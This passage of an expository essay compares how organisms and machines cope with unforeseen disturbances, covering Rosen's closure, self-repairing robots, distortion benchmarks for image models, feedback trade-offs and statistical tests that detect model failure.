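They attribute the first two claims to Rosen and the third mainly to Maturana, Varela and the enactive school. Only the first directly challenges the idea that a program could have an organism's robustness. A calculator adds correctly even though no finite set of axioms proves every truth of arithmetic, and an autopilot can keep an aircraft level without explaining how minds work.

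### Simulating self-production and carrying it out

Rosen distinguished a simulation from a model. As Mossio and colleagues explain, he required a model to have efficient causes arranged like those of the thing it models. A Turing machine has only one efficient cause, the head that reads and writes the tape, and nobody has built a Turing machine that makes its own head. A computer can therefore simulate closure by representing efficient causes as data, without becoming closed. Mossio and colleagues accept this and claim only that the simulation is possible.

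Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, apply the same distinction to consciousness. They cite the philosopher John Searle's point that a simulated storm gets no one wet, and conclude that only a system that physically carries out the right processes could be conscious. They do not restrict those processes to biology, so an artificial system might carry them out too.

How much the distinction matters for robustness depends on which function has to survive. Suppose a computer stores the three programs above as files, and somebody deletes one. The other two can restore it. If f is missing, Φ can write it again from B, and if B is missing, f can return it once there is food. Self-production protects the files but not the computer, and if the power supply fails, all three programs stop. A simulated cell that repairs its simulated membrane has the same limits.

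The trio also shows how self-production can spread an error. If somebody alters B so that it returns a faulty version of Φ, the old f still holds a good copy. But if Φ writes a new f from the altered B before anyone uses the old f, the good copy is lost. A backup outside the loop would have been safer.

Bishop and Nasuto make a stronger claim, relying on Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen who developed Rosen's proofs. They write that closure is all or nothing, so no gradual addition of mechanical parts could produce it, any more than stacking bricks could reach the Moon. But gradual steps can produce an all-or-nothing property. A stone arch either stands by itself or does not, yet masons build it one stone at a time on a wooden support. Rubin and colleagues describe a chemical case studied by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. He argued that a mixture with enough kinds of molecule very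 probably includes a set whose members speed up the reactions that make every member the surroundings do not supply. Such a set falls short of Rosen's closure, but it is a closed loop that appears suddenly after gradual additions. People also seem to fail a strict test of closure, because they need microbes to make their vitamin B12. A defender of Louie could count the vitamin as raw material, but would then have to explain why a processor supplied to a robot is not raw material too.

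Today's AI systems are far from physical closure. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that language models can now keep memories, use tools and change what they do in response to the results. But these systems do not make the chips, electricity or training procedures they depend on. A program that earned money and rented its own servers would maintain itself in one more respect, but it would still depend on people to make the servers.

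Even complete closure would not determine how well a system survives. Rubin and colleagues mention viability theory, a branch of mathematics that studies the conditions under which a system can keep going, whatever produced it. Its central idea is the viability kernel, the set of states from which a system can continue without breaking the limits on its survival. Suppose a robot uses one per cent of its battery for every metre it travels. With 30 per cent left, it is inside the kernel if the nearest charger is 20 metres away. If the charger is 40 metres away, the robot is already outside the kernel, although it is still running normally. A robot that makes its own parts could have a much smaller kernel than one that makes none.

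*Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* translates Rosen's diagram into a language for describing interacting chemical processes, then simulates it with random variation in the timing of reactions. Some runs reached a steady state, while others were active at first and then went quiet. The same starting values could occasionally lead to either result, and small disturbances could tip the system from survival to collapse. The simulations did not cover the full range of starting values, so other versions may be more robust, but these runs count against the idea that closure is enough for robustness.

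Rosen's original scheme also includes little about how the parts might change. The later version that Jaeger and colleagues favour stays closed to efficient causation but lets the form of its components vary, so an organism can adapt and evolve while its parts keep making one another. In this version, much of the robustness would come from variation and whatever keeps the useful variants.

### Experiments with self-maintaining robots and networks

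No one has yet built a machine with the full closure of a cell, but several experimenters have given machines one part of it and then disturbed the machines.

In *Homeostatic Adaptation to Inversion of the Visual Field and Other Sensorimotor Disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo simulated a wheeled robot with a light sensor on each side. An evolutionary algorithm selected neural networks that steered the robot towards lamps and also kept each artificial neuron's activity within a set range. Whenever a neuron's activity left that range, the strengths of its incoming connections changed until it returned. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened during evolution. The robot turned away from the lamps at first, but some of the networks slowly reorganised themselves until it approached the lamps again.

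The recovery is striking because the networks had not met this disturbance before. The mechanism is Ashby's ultrastability with neurons in place of magnets, and no part of the robot made its own components. The neurons could stay in range without the robot finding lamps. But selection had rewarded robots for doing both, which favoured networks in which losing the lamp also pushed the neurons out of range. Where this link was weak, the neurons could stay in range while the robot ignored the light. The recovery therefore depended on feedback and on the link that evolution had built between internal stability and the task. Di Paolo later worked with Hiroyuki Iizuka on strengthening that link.

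In *Need Is All You Need* (2022), Kingson Man, Antonio Damasio and Hartmut Neven tried to give neural networks something closer to vulnerability. They trained the networks to classify pictures of handwritten digits and items of clothing. Mistakes have no effect on an ordinary classifier except to worsen its score. In this design, what the network perceived and how it classified the image could also change its learning rate, which determines how strongly it adjusts its connections after each example. The network therefore had an internal condition to regulate, and accurate classification helped regulate it.

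The experimenters then changed which labels belonged to which pictures, so that a picture of a three might now be labelled a seven. The homeostatic networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. A regulated learning rate can help a learner drop old associations quickly once they become false. But a designer could also write a rule that raised the learning rate whenever recent errors increased. If a network with that rule did equally well, the benefit would come from the extra feedback and not from having something at stake. The homeostatic networks also did not repair or replace any of their own parts, so the result concerns regulation more than self-production.

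Regenerating patterns allow a clearer comparison. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo, Eyvind Niklasson and Levin trained a grid of simulated cells to grow from a single starting cell into a picture, such as a lizard. All the cells used the same small neural network. Each cell could sense only itself and its immediate neighbours, and none held a copy of the whole picture.

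When the training rewarded the cells only for producing the picture at about the right time, many patterns later decayed or grew out of control. When it also rewarded them for keeping the picture, the patterns became stable. After the researchers erased parts of these stable patterns, some regrew much of what they had lost without being trained to, while others failed to regrow or grew wildly. When the researchers also erased patches during training, the patterns regrew far more reliably.

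Self-maintenance therefore produced some robustness. A rule that corrects drift in a picture can also repair damage, because both are departures from the same target. But most of the reliability came from training on damage. Although the cells maintained the picture, they depended on a computer to maintain the rule for regrowing it, unlike a lizard. Damage to that rule would have affected every cell at once.

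Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues have since taken a step in this direction with physical machines. In *Robot Metabolism* (2025), they built robots from identical bars that lengthen, shorten and connect magnetically at their ends. A single bar can crawl. Several can join into flat shapes and then into a three-dimensional body, which can add bars from its surroundings or from other robots. A robot shaped like a tetrahedron picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick to move downhill faster. The design also lets a robot replace a broken bar with a working one.

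Unlike the simulated lizard, these robots change the bodies on which their own operation depends. If a robot replaces a broken bar and walks on, self-maintenance has clearly contributed to its robustness. Its interchangeable bars contribute too, and they are a kind of redundancy that engineers already use. The word "metabolism" also somewhat overstates the robot's similarity to an animal. An animal breaks down food and makes its own proteins from the pieces, whereas the robot takes in complete bars, each with a motor and a battery that people made. With plenty of spare bars nearby, it could keep going without a technician, but a fault shared by every bar would disable both the robot and its spares.

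## Do machines resist only the disturbances they were designed for?

A robot that swaps a broken bar for a spare is coping with a fault its designers planned for. Critics of AI often conclude from such cases that machines withstand only the disturbances their designers specified, while organisms also cope with unspecified ones. Ashby's glass fibre is an exception for machines, and the hen on the golf ball is one for organisms. But single exceptions don't rule out a large difference between most machines and most organisms.

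### What a robust design guarantees

Engineers often design for the worst case. They write down a disturbance set D, and for each possible design x and each disturbance d in D they estimate a loss L(x, d), which measures how badly the design does under that disturbance. They then choose the design x* whose worst loss is smallest:

x* = arg min over x of [ max over d in D of L(x, d) ]

Suppose a company is choosing tyres for a delivery robot and considers only rain and ice. Soft tyres would delay the robot by two minutes in rain and nine on ice, while studded tyres would delay it by four minutes in rain and five on ice. The rule picks the studded tyres and guarantees, if these estimates are right, that neither rain nor ice will delay the robot by more than five minutes. The calculation doesn't include loose gravel, so it gives no reason to expect a delay of one minute there rather than an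 hour.

The critics' claim goes further. Let T be the set of disturbances under which the finished machine performs acceptably. Successful robust design ensures that T contains everything in D. The critics claim that T contains nothing else, so that the machine tolerates nothing its designers left out. This does not follow from successful design, and taken strictly it is false even of an umbrella designed for rain, which also keeps off the sun. General robustness requires T to extend well beyond D, so the useful question is how far it extends in machines and whether it extends further in organisms.

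A designer can sometimes extend the guarantee by making a further assumption. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) derives a limit on a classifier's losses under attacks absent from its training. The limit depends on how much the classifier's internal features vary under the training attacks. The limit is useful only if features that stay steady under those attacks also stay fairly steady under the new one, and nobody can check this for an unforeseen attack.

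Disturbances outside D are especially dangerous when attackers are involved, because attackers look for them. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe how spammers misspelt suspicious words to get past filters that examined the text of emails. In 2005 spammers began putting the whole message inside a picture, which the text filters could not read. Biggio and Roli conclude that designers who only react to past attacks cannot prevent new kinds, and they recommend simulating possible attacks before releasing a system. Simulation enlarges D but still leaves some disturbances outside it. Gravel does not search for weak spots as a spammer does, so a machine may cope much better with unforeseen accidents than with unforeseen opponents.

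### Networks trained on particular distortions

The clearest evidence for the critics comes from experiments on image recognition in the late 2010s. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared how well people and neural networks sort pictures into 16 categories, such as dogs, cars and chairs. They distorted the pictures in twelve ways, for example by blurring them, rotating them or adding random noise. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the people made 82,880 judgements. Three standard networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people when the colours were changed. People did better with the other distortions, slightly for some and by a large margin for others.

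Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion classified pictures with that distortion better than people did, but the training often didn't help with other distortions. One network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing when the noise instead made each pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to a person. Other networks trained on eight distortions at once and did well on all eight, but they got only 11 to 14 per cent right on a kind of noise missing from their training. Guessing would have given about 6 per cent, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70.

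In these networks T barely extended beyond D, at least for noise. Many of the exact distortions were presumably new to the people too, so their success shows that wider robustness is physically possible. But the specially trained networks had seen only pictures from the 16 categories, while each person had spent a lifetime seeing things in fog, rain and dusk. The people therefore differed from the networks in the breadth of their experience as well as in being organisms.

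Adversarial training applies the worst-case formula almost literally. A program searches for the small change to a picture that most misleads the network, the network learns from the changed picture, and the two steps repeat many times. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks this way, each against one or more of eight kinds of attack. They then tested how well the protection carried over to other kinds. On their scale, a network scores 100 against an attack if it does about as well as the best networks trained against that attack.

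In the most widely studied attack, the attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Kang and colleagues found that raising this limit from 8 to 32 during training protected networks better inside D but made them more vulnerable outside it. The networks' score against the same attack rose from 82.6 to 88.1, while their average score against six unforeseen attacks, which included simulated fog and snow, fell from 42.2 to 31.8.

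However, the same experiments count against the strict form of the claim. Another kind of attack can change some pixels a lot as long as the total change stays small. Training against this attack raised the average score on the six unforeseen attacks from 14.0 to 50.7, although accuracy on untouched pictures fell from 86.7 to 76.8 per cent. The networks became better at recognising warped and snowy pictures without training on either. Adding a second attack to the training doubled the computing and raised the score only to 50.9, so training against more disturbances does not always help much. A method called AugMix, which randomly mixes simple alterations of each training picture, raised another network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without using any attacks, and slightly improved its accuracy on untouched pictures.

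Borrowing from biology has also helped. Nautilus' *AI Researchers Fight Noise by Turning to Biology* reports that James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT built a network with some features of the visual cortex, including artificial neurons that fire partly at random. It beat adversarial training only on kinds of attack that the training had not included, which are the relevant ones here. The random firing contributed most, and designers can add it to a network that has no metabolism.

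### Models trained on the web

Most of these networks learned from photographs that researchers had selected and labelled. Newer image models often learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or more, collected from the web with little filtering. They do much better on the old tests. In 2021, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* reported that the best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on 17 sets of distorted pictures.

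This success is hard to interpret. T has certainly grown, but partly because D has grown too, since the web pictures used in training include many that are blurred, noisy or badly compressed. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) suggests that this is why models that answer questions about pictures cope fairly well with many common distortions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) examined CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match web pictures with their captions, and found that its skill with sketches and other renditions came largely from having seen such pictures in training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) concludes that current tests may overestimate how well such models handle the unfamiliar.

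A better test controls what the model has seen in training. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) did this by training versions of CLIP on different mixtures of visual styles. More varied mixtures helped the models with styles left out of training, although they still failed on some. Varied training therefore seems to help models resist some disturbances they were not trained on.

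Another way to test models fairly is to invent distortions so strange that they hardly occur on the web. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) made six, each at five strengths. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other, similarly coloured pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models and collected 11,400 judgements in the laboratory from 19 people classifying the same kinds of picture. The best model did far better than the best person on three of the distortions. On the other three, including the mosaic, they did about equally well, though people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

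This is the best evidence here against the critics' claim about machines, though comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people favours the models a little, and nobody can rule out that the billions of training pictures include something similar. The models also do not see as people do, since the two often made mistakes on different pictures. But robustness depends on whether a system keeps its function, so a model that still recognises a dog meets that test even if it does so differently from people.

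Li and colleagues also gave one large model, already trained on two billion web pictures, extra training on the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent on the vertical lines and from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent on pictures covered with stickers. Guessing among the 16 categories would give about 6 per cent, so the model did far better than chance even before it was trained specifically for these distortions, though much worse than it did afterwards.

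Newer models also have surprising weak spots. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 freely available models that answer questions about pictures, using 49 kinds of alteration and 133 settings. On a test of everyday visual questions, between 64 and 90 per cent of the mild distortions lowered the nine main models' scores by no more than one percentage point. But the worst setting lowered each model's score by between 26 and 34 points. A mild blur resembling frosted glass lowered scores by about 8 points on average, while making the picture much darker lowered them by only 1.6.

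Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 strongest distortions. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since turning it over can change the right answer to a question about what is above what. Saxena and colleagues did not test people or the leading commercial systems, so their results do not show whether people would have done better or whether larger models share the weaknesses. They do show that T is large in these models but has unexpected gaps, so a designer cannot judge by eye which disturbances a model will tolerate.

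### No system is robust to everything

Organisms have such holes too, so the limited foresight of machines' designers may not fully explain them. Kim (2005), in *On the Stability and Robustness of Biological Systems*, argues that the No Free Lunch theorem rules out completely general robustness for both organisms and machines.

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the theorem in 1997, for programs that search for the best option among finitely many. All search methods that never retry an option do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options. Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning programs the year before. Suppose a learner tries two of three switches, finds that both turn on a light, and has to predict whether the third will. Both answers fit what it has seen, and if the two possibilities count equally,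 either prediction is right half the time.

The theorem depends on giving every conceivable world equal weight, including worlds in which the past is no guide to the future. In a real house, switches that look alike usually work alike, so the learner that expects the third switch to work will do better. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore does not settle their question. They were interested only in natural pictures with various distortions, a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and people's scores show that one system can handle many such distortions at once.

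Kim is therefore right that no system can outperform every other in every conceivable world. But to be generally robust, a system only has to cope with more than its designers, training or ancestry prepared it for, in a world with regularities it can exploit. The theorem does not rule this out for machines or organisms.

Kim's biological observations are more useful than the theorem. A human brain and a beehive each work only within a narrow range of temperatures, and blood sugar must also stay within tight limits. Kim doubts that organisms can function in more states than machines can, and thinks they differ mainly in controlling such quantities for themselves. Bees that fan a hot hive keep it from reaching the temperature at which the brood would die, without becoming able to live at a higher temperature. On this view, an organism's advantage lies less in having a large T than in staying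 inside it. Machines can do this too, as a computer does when it slows down to avoid overheating, but Kim thinks they usually do much less of it.

### Robustness that creates fragility

Jean Carlson and John Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999) gives another reason to expect gaps. The paper models a forest where sparks fall more often in some places than in others, and each fire burns every tree connected to the one where it starts. A designer places firebreaks to save as many trees as possible on average.

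A forest with a single row of 100 plots shows the effect. The owner can afford five firebreaks, and lightning has always struck within the first 20 plots. If the owner clears every fourth plot there, a fire started by the usual lightning can burn at most three trees, compared with 16 if the breaks were spread evenly along the row. But if a camper drops a match in plot 60, the fire will burn all 80 trees beyond the last break, whereas evenly spread breaks would limit it to 16. A small flaw can be just as bad. If a seedling grows in the last firebreak, ordinary lightning beside it will burn 84 trees.

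Carlson and Doyle called such systems robust yet fragile, because they tolerate the disturbances that shaped them very well but are unusually sensitive to rare disturbances and design flaws. They expected the same of organisms, since natural selection also adjusts them to the disturbances they commonly meet. Gluck, McNamara and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness in a Variable Environment*, similarly argue that natural selection can fit organisms too closely to the recent past. They add that engineers can use theories to protect a machine against conditions nobody has yet experienced, which natural selection cannot do.

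The forest's fragility comes from a limited number of firebreaks, and an owner with more money could reduce it. In a feedback system, part of the trade-off is mathematical. The American engineer Hendrik Bode found it in the 1940s while working on amplifiers. Let S(ω) be the size of the error that a disturbance of frequency ω causes with feedback, divided by the size of the error it would cause without feedback. A value of 0.5 means that feedback halves the error, and a value of 2 means that feedback doubles it. Then

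∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative wherever feedback reduces the error and positive wherever feedback increases it, so any reduction at some frequencies requires an increase at others. Suppose feedback halves every error between frequencies 0 and 10, which contributes about −6.9 to the integral. If the increase is confined to a band 10 units wide, errors there will double. If it is spread evenly over a band 100 units wide, they will grow by only about 7 per cent. Real controllers respond over a limited range of frequencies, which limits how widely they can spread the increase.

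A driver can feel the same effect on a windy bridge. Steering against a steady side wind is easy, but when gusts come about as fast as the driver can react, each correction comes as its gust is dying away and pushes the car further off course.

The formula holds for a linear system that is stable without feedback and whose response fades quickly enough at high frequencies. If the system is unstable without feedback, the integral must be greater than zero, which makes the trade-off worse. None of these conditions depends on whether the system is alive, and the trade-off also appears in living cells.

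Fiona Chandra, Gentian Buzi and Doyle demonstrated it in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (2011). In glycolysis, cells break down sugar to make ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for most of their work. The early steps use some ATP, and the later steps produce more than was used. ATP also inhibits an early enzyme, so the process speeds up when ATP runs low. If the cell suddenly needs more energy, this feedback counteracts the shortage, but it begins by using still more ATP.

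In Chandra, Buzi and Doyle's model, stronger feedback brings the ATP level closer to its target in the long run but makes it swing more on the way there. Beyond a certain strength, the level keeps oscillating, as biologists have seen in yeast. A weighted form of Bode's integral describes this limit. The cell cannot avoid the trade-off by spreading the extra fluctuation over high frequencies, because they count for little in the integral. It can ease the trade-off by making more of the later enzymes, but this takes energy and material. Chandra, Buzi and Doyle conclude that the oscillations are a side effect of combining efficiency with robustness and have no purpose of their own.

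This result counts against the view that self-production frees organisms from the limits of engineered control. Self-production has advantages, but it makes glycolysis harder to regulate. Glycolysis has to use some of its own product to make more, so its trade-off is harsher than that of a comparable process with an outside energy supply.

### Organisms in unfamiliar surroundings

The best examples of living things coping with unfamiliar conditions are organisms that thrive where their ancestors never lived. Lehman and colleagues cite invasive species, and people who learn to drive in the United States and then manage to drive in Britain. In January 2025 they thought it far too ambitious to expect a self-driving program trained only on American data to do the same. This human flexibility is impressive, but a visiting driver can read about the rules beforehand and knows from the start that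 traffic will be on the other side.

But successful invaders, such as the zebra mussels, are a selected group. In *The Varying Success of Invaders* (1996), Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed as a rule of thumb that about one introduced species in ten establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. The rate varies a great deal. In *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (2005), Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found that about half of the fish, mammal and bird species that people had moved between the two continents established themselves, and about half of those spread. These figures are probably slight overestimates, because people are less likely to record failed introductions. Still, animals often do well in a new place, though failure is also common.

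The general problem is survivorship bias, which arises when failures disappear before anyone can count them. Flack, Hammerstein and Krakauer note in *Robustness in Biological and Social Systems* that biologists see few defective mutants in nature partly because most of them die early. News coverage creates a milder bias in the opposite direction for machines, since it reports the car that hits a lorry but not the one that avoids an unfamiliar obstacle. Comparing the most successful animals with the least successful machines will therefore exaggerate any difference between them.

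Some organisms fail badly because they do what worked for their ancestors, which biologists call an evolutionary trap. György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics described one in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (1998). Mayflies find water by the polarised light it reflects. Light reflected from dry asphalt is polarised in a similar way, sometimes more strongly, so the mayflies swarm over the road and lay eggs that dry out and die. A mayfly has far more at stake than an image classifier does, yet it makes much the same error by relying on a cue that was dependable in the past.

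Island animals show how closely robustness can depend on the threats an animal's ancestors faced. In *Island tameness*, William Cooper, Alexander Pyron and Theodore Garland (2014) compared how close a person could come to lizards of 66 species before they fled. Lizards let people come closer on islands than on the mainland, and closer still on more remote islands, which tend to have fewer predators. Such animals can be helpless when a predator arrives. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without any such snake.

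Kim concludes more generally that an animal may handle something new to it because its ancestors met that thing often enough to adapt. The disturbances its ancestors met then correspond to those a designer prepares a machine for. Many claims about organisms are therefore hard to check, because a researcher can search a model's training pictures for blurred dogs but has no similar record of what a lizard's ancestors experienced.

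Ancestral exposure does not explain all of an organism's resistance to disturbance. In the early twentieth century the immunologist Karl Landsteiner attached synthetic chemicals to proteins and injected them into animals, which made antibodies that recognised the chemicals. The animals' ancestors could not have met some of these substances. The immune system succeeds because it produces an enormous variety of antibodies and multiplies those that fit. Evolution prepared animals for unfamiliar molecules in general, but not for these in particular, so the organism's T clearly extends beyond its D. By the same standard, a network's T extends beyond its D when varied training enables it to recognise a distortion it has never seen.

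### The contrast that remains

Experiments with pictures suggest that machines and organisms differ in degree, and the best machines now do better on some artificial distortions. But recognising objects is only one function. The people in Li and colleagues' experiment could also find the laboratory and follow the instructions, and few if any of the 58 models could have done both. If general robustness includes maintaining many functions in many kinds of situation, people still have a considerable advantage over these models.

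It is less clear that organisms have this advantage because they are organisms. A mayfly also produces itself, but it lacks most of what makes people so adaptable, including long childhoods, language, tools, and theories about things they have never encountered. If self-production were the main source of general robustness, mayflies and island birds should have much more of it than they do. This pattern better fits the idea that varied experience and flexible learning matter most, and machines, like animals, can have both to different degrees.

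The picture scores do not show another difference between people and the models, because both had to choose one of 16 categories however strange the picture was. Outside the laboratory, a person who saw the world break up into bent vertical lines would seek medical help instead of continuing to guess what the objects were.

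## How a program could tell that its own model has failed

To recover when its model of the world fails, a program would have to notice the failure, find out which part of the model is wrong, form a better model and avoid doing damage in the meantime. These are separate abilities. A smoke alarm can detect a fire without finding its source, and a program that can repair its model won't do so if it doesn't notice that the model has failed.

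A program must detect that its model has failed before it can correct the failure, which seems puzzling because it interprets everything through that model. People often notice such failures when something they took for granted stops working, which Winograd and Flores called a breakdown. It is less obvious what would serve this purpose in a program.

### Why Bayesian updating does not notice

Many learning programs compare explanations by Bayesian updating. The program gives each hypothesis h a probability before it sees any data, then revises that probability by the rule

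P(h | data) = P(data | h) × P(h) / P(data)

Here P(data | h) is the probability of the data if h is true, and P(data) is the sum of P(data | h) × P(h) over all the program's hypotheses. Dividing by this sum makes the revised probabilities add up to 1.

A learning program's hypothesis class is the set of explanations it can represent and compare. The class is misspecified when none of these explanations matches the process that generates the data. The division by P(data) in Bayes' rule hides this misspecification. Suppose a medical program knows only two diseases and initially treats them as equally probable. A patient has symptoms that appear in one in a million people with the first disease and one in a billion with the second. The program gives the first disease a probability of 99.9 per cent, although the symptoms may be typical of a third disease it does not know.

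More data can make this worse. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, review what happens to a misspecified program as observations accumulate. In simplified form, the probability of each hypothesis becomes roughly proportional to

P(h) × exp(−n [d(h) − d*])

where n is the number of observations, d(h) measures how much worse h predicts each observation, on average, than the true process would, and d* is the value of d for the best hypothesis in the class. If h is worse than the best hypothesis by 0.1, then 100 observations make it about 22,000 times less probable relative to the best. But only the difference between d(h) and d* counts. A program whose best hypothesis is nearly right and a program whose best hypothesis is hopeless can therefore become equally certain, and equally fast.

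The certainty may not even be stable. Suppose a coin is fair, but a program allows only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Getting 20 more heads than tails is common in 400 tosses, and it makes the odds more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of 0.6. If tails later move 20 ahead, the odds will be just as strong in favour of 0.4, and the program can keep switching between confident errors indefinitely.

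Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis doesn't solve the problem, because updating requires a probability for the data under every hypothesis, and nobody knows how probable a patient's symptoms are if the cause is something nobody has thought of. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if one could calculate this probability, including the extra hypothesis would generally change the results a great deal.

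### A hundred coin tosses

Suppose a program is learning how a coin behaves. It assumes the tosses are independent, so it only has to learn the chance θ of heads, and at first it treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally probable. It then sees 100 tosses that strictly alternate between heads and tails.

If the tosses are independent, the probability of this sequence is θ⁵⁰(1 − θ)⁵⁰, which is the same for any other order of 50 heads and 50 tails. The order therefore has no effect on what the program learns. Its estimate of θ settles at 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and it keeps giving even odds on each toss even though the alternating pattern makes the next one easy to predict. After 10,000 alternating tosses, the standard deviation would be only 0.005, but the program's predictions would be no better.

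A simple check called a runs test exposes the error. A run is an unbroken series of identical results, so HHTTT contains two runs. If 50 heads and 50 tails come in random order, the expected number of runs is 51, with a standard deviation of about 5. The alternating sequence has 100 runs, about 9.8 standard deviations too many. This is overwhelming evidence against independence, and obtaining it doesn't require a rival explanation.

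Now suppose the coin produces the pattern HHTT 25 times in a row. This sequence has 50 runs, only one fewer than expected, so it easily passes the same test, even though anyone who has spotted the pattern can predict every toss. The runs test detects results that switch too often or too rarely, and these switch about as often as they would by chance.

A defender of Bayesian updating could propose a larger hypothesis class, which would handle the alternating coin but not every pattern. Suppose the program also considered the hypothesis that each toss differs from the one before with some unknown probability r. If all values of r are equally probable at first, the alternating sequence has a probability of 1 in 200 under this hypothesis, compared with about 1 in 10³¹ if the tosses are independent. Even if the program initially thought the new hypothesis a billion times less probable, updating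 would strongly favour it. But the repeating pattern HHTT switches at 49 of 99 opportunities, so the program would conclude that r is about one half and go back to giving even odds.

One can add a hypothesis for HHTT as well, but someone has to think of it. Gelman and Shalizi see no hope of including every process that might be correct. They are sympathetic to flexible models with infinitely many parameters, but point out that these models also rest on assumptions, often including some form of independence.

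### Checking a model against what it predicts

The runs test belongs to a broader family of predictive checks, which the statisticians George Box and Donald Rubin promoted in the 1980s. One fits a model to the data, uses the fitted model to simulate many new data sets of the same size, and sees whether the real data look like the simulated ones. To put a number on the comparison, one chooses a quantity T, such as the number of runs, and calculates

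p = Pr(T(simulated data) ≥ T(real data))

If p is very close to 0 or 1, the real data would be surprising if the model were true.

Nalborczyk's *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking* describes a psychologist who books 90 half-hour appointments with volunteers over a week, 55 of whom turn up. The model assumes that each volunteer turns up or stays away independently of the others. The real record switches between presence and absence 28 times. In 10,000 weeks simulated from the model, the average is about 42 switches, and only 71 weeks have 28 or fewer. The model gets the attendance rate right but misses that absences come in clusters. Nalborczyk attributes the clusters to the time of day, since volunteers seem most likely to stay away early in the morning, around lunch and late in the afternoon.

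A check like this can reject a model before anyone has a better one. Gelman and Shalizi compare this situation to physics around 1900, when oddities such as Mercury's orbit had made it clear that something was wrong with Newtonian physics, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist.

A check can also suggest how to change a model. Gelman and his colleagues wanted to know how income affects voting in each American state. Their first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. When they plotted its predictions beside the survey results, the two did not match, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

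However, it was the researchers, not the updating program, who looked at the graphs. Gelman and Shalizi compare the program to an employee and the statistician to an employer who has to check the employee's work. A critic of AI would be partly right to say that this leaves the real judgement to a person. A program can run the simulations and compare the results by itself, but people choose which quantities to compare by thinking about which errors would matter and what those errors would look like.

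The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a model only if the test would probably have caught an error in it. By this standard, passing the runs test is good evidence that a coin doesn't alternate, but almost no evidence that it doesn't repeat HHTT.

Checks can also be too sensitive. Gelman and Shalizi say that every model in social science is false, and that enough data would show that any of them is. The same is true of a robot's map that puts each wall a millimetre out of place. A robot that stopped to correct every error it found in its map would never deliver anything. It needs a standard, based on its task, for which errors matter.

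### Checks that run all the time

A running program has to test its model before all the data are in. But if it repeats an ordinary test after every observation, it will eventually reject even a true model, because chance will produce a run of results that seems to contradict it. Sequential tests prevent or limit these false rejections.

The British statistician E. S. Page introduced one of the best known, the cumulative sum, in 1954. It keeps a running total S of prediction errors:

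S(new) = max(0, S(old) + error − k)

and gives an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k lets small errors drain away. Suppose a delivery robot predicts the length of each trip, with k set at one minute and h at five. If its trips start to take two minutes longer than predicted, S grows by one minute per trip and the alarm comes on the sixth. A single trip that takes seven minutes too long sets it off at once. The test does not need to know whether the cause is snow, a worn wheel or a new one-way street. A lower limit would detect trouble sooner but give more false alarms.

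Another method, which goes back to the French mathematician Jean Ville in the 1930s, treats a test as a bet against the model. Suppose the program's model is now that the coin is fair and its tosses are independent. A bettor starts with £1 and, before each toss, bets half the money at even odds that the result will differ from the last one. If the model is true, the bettor has at most a one in a thousand chance of reaching £1,000, however long the betting lasts. With the alternating coin, the bettor's money grows by half at every toss and passes £1,000 after 18 switches.

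The same bettor does badly with HHTT, losing a quarter of the money every two tosses. But another bettor, who bets half the money each time that the toss will differ from the one two places earlier, always wins. The program can divide the original pound among a thousand bettors with different strategies, and the same guarantee applies to their combined money. The successful bettor then starts with a thousandth of a pound, but needs only about 18 extra wins to make up for it. A program can therefore look for many kinds of failure at once without waiting much longer for a result.

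### A test for every pattern

In a sense, one test can cover every pattern. *Randomness Tests* (Shen, 2020) describes such a test, based on the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given sequence, which is called the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. A million tosses that repeat HHTT have a very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. For most sequences, no program is much shorter than the sequence itself. If a sequence of n tosses has complexity C, then n − C measures how far it departs from what a fair coin would produce. Fewer than about one sequence in a million has a complexity more than 20 bits below its length, so a shortfall that large is strong evidence that something other than chance is at work.

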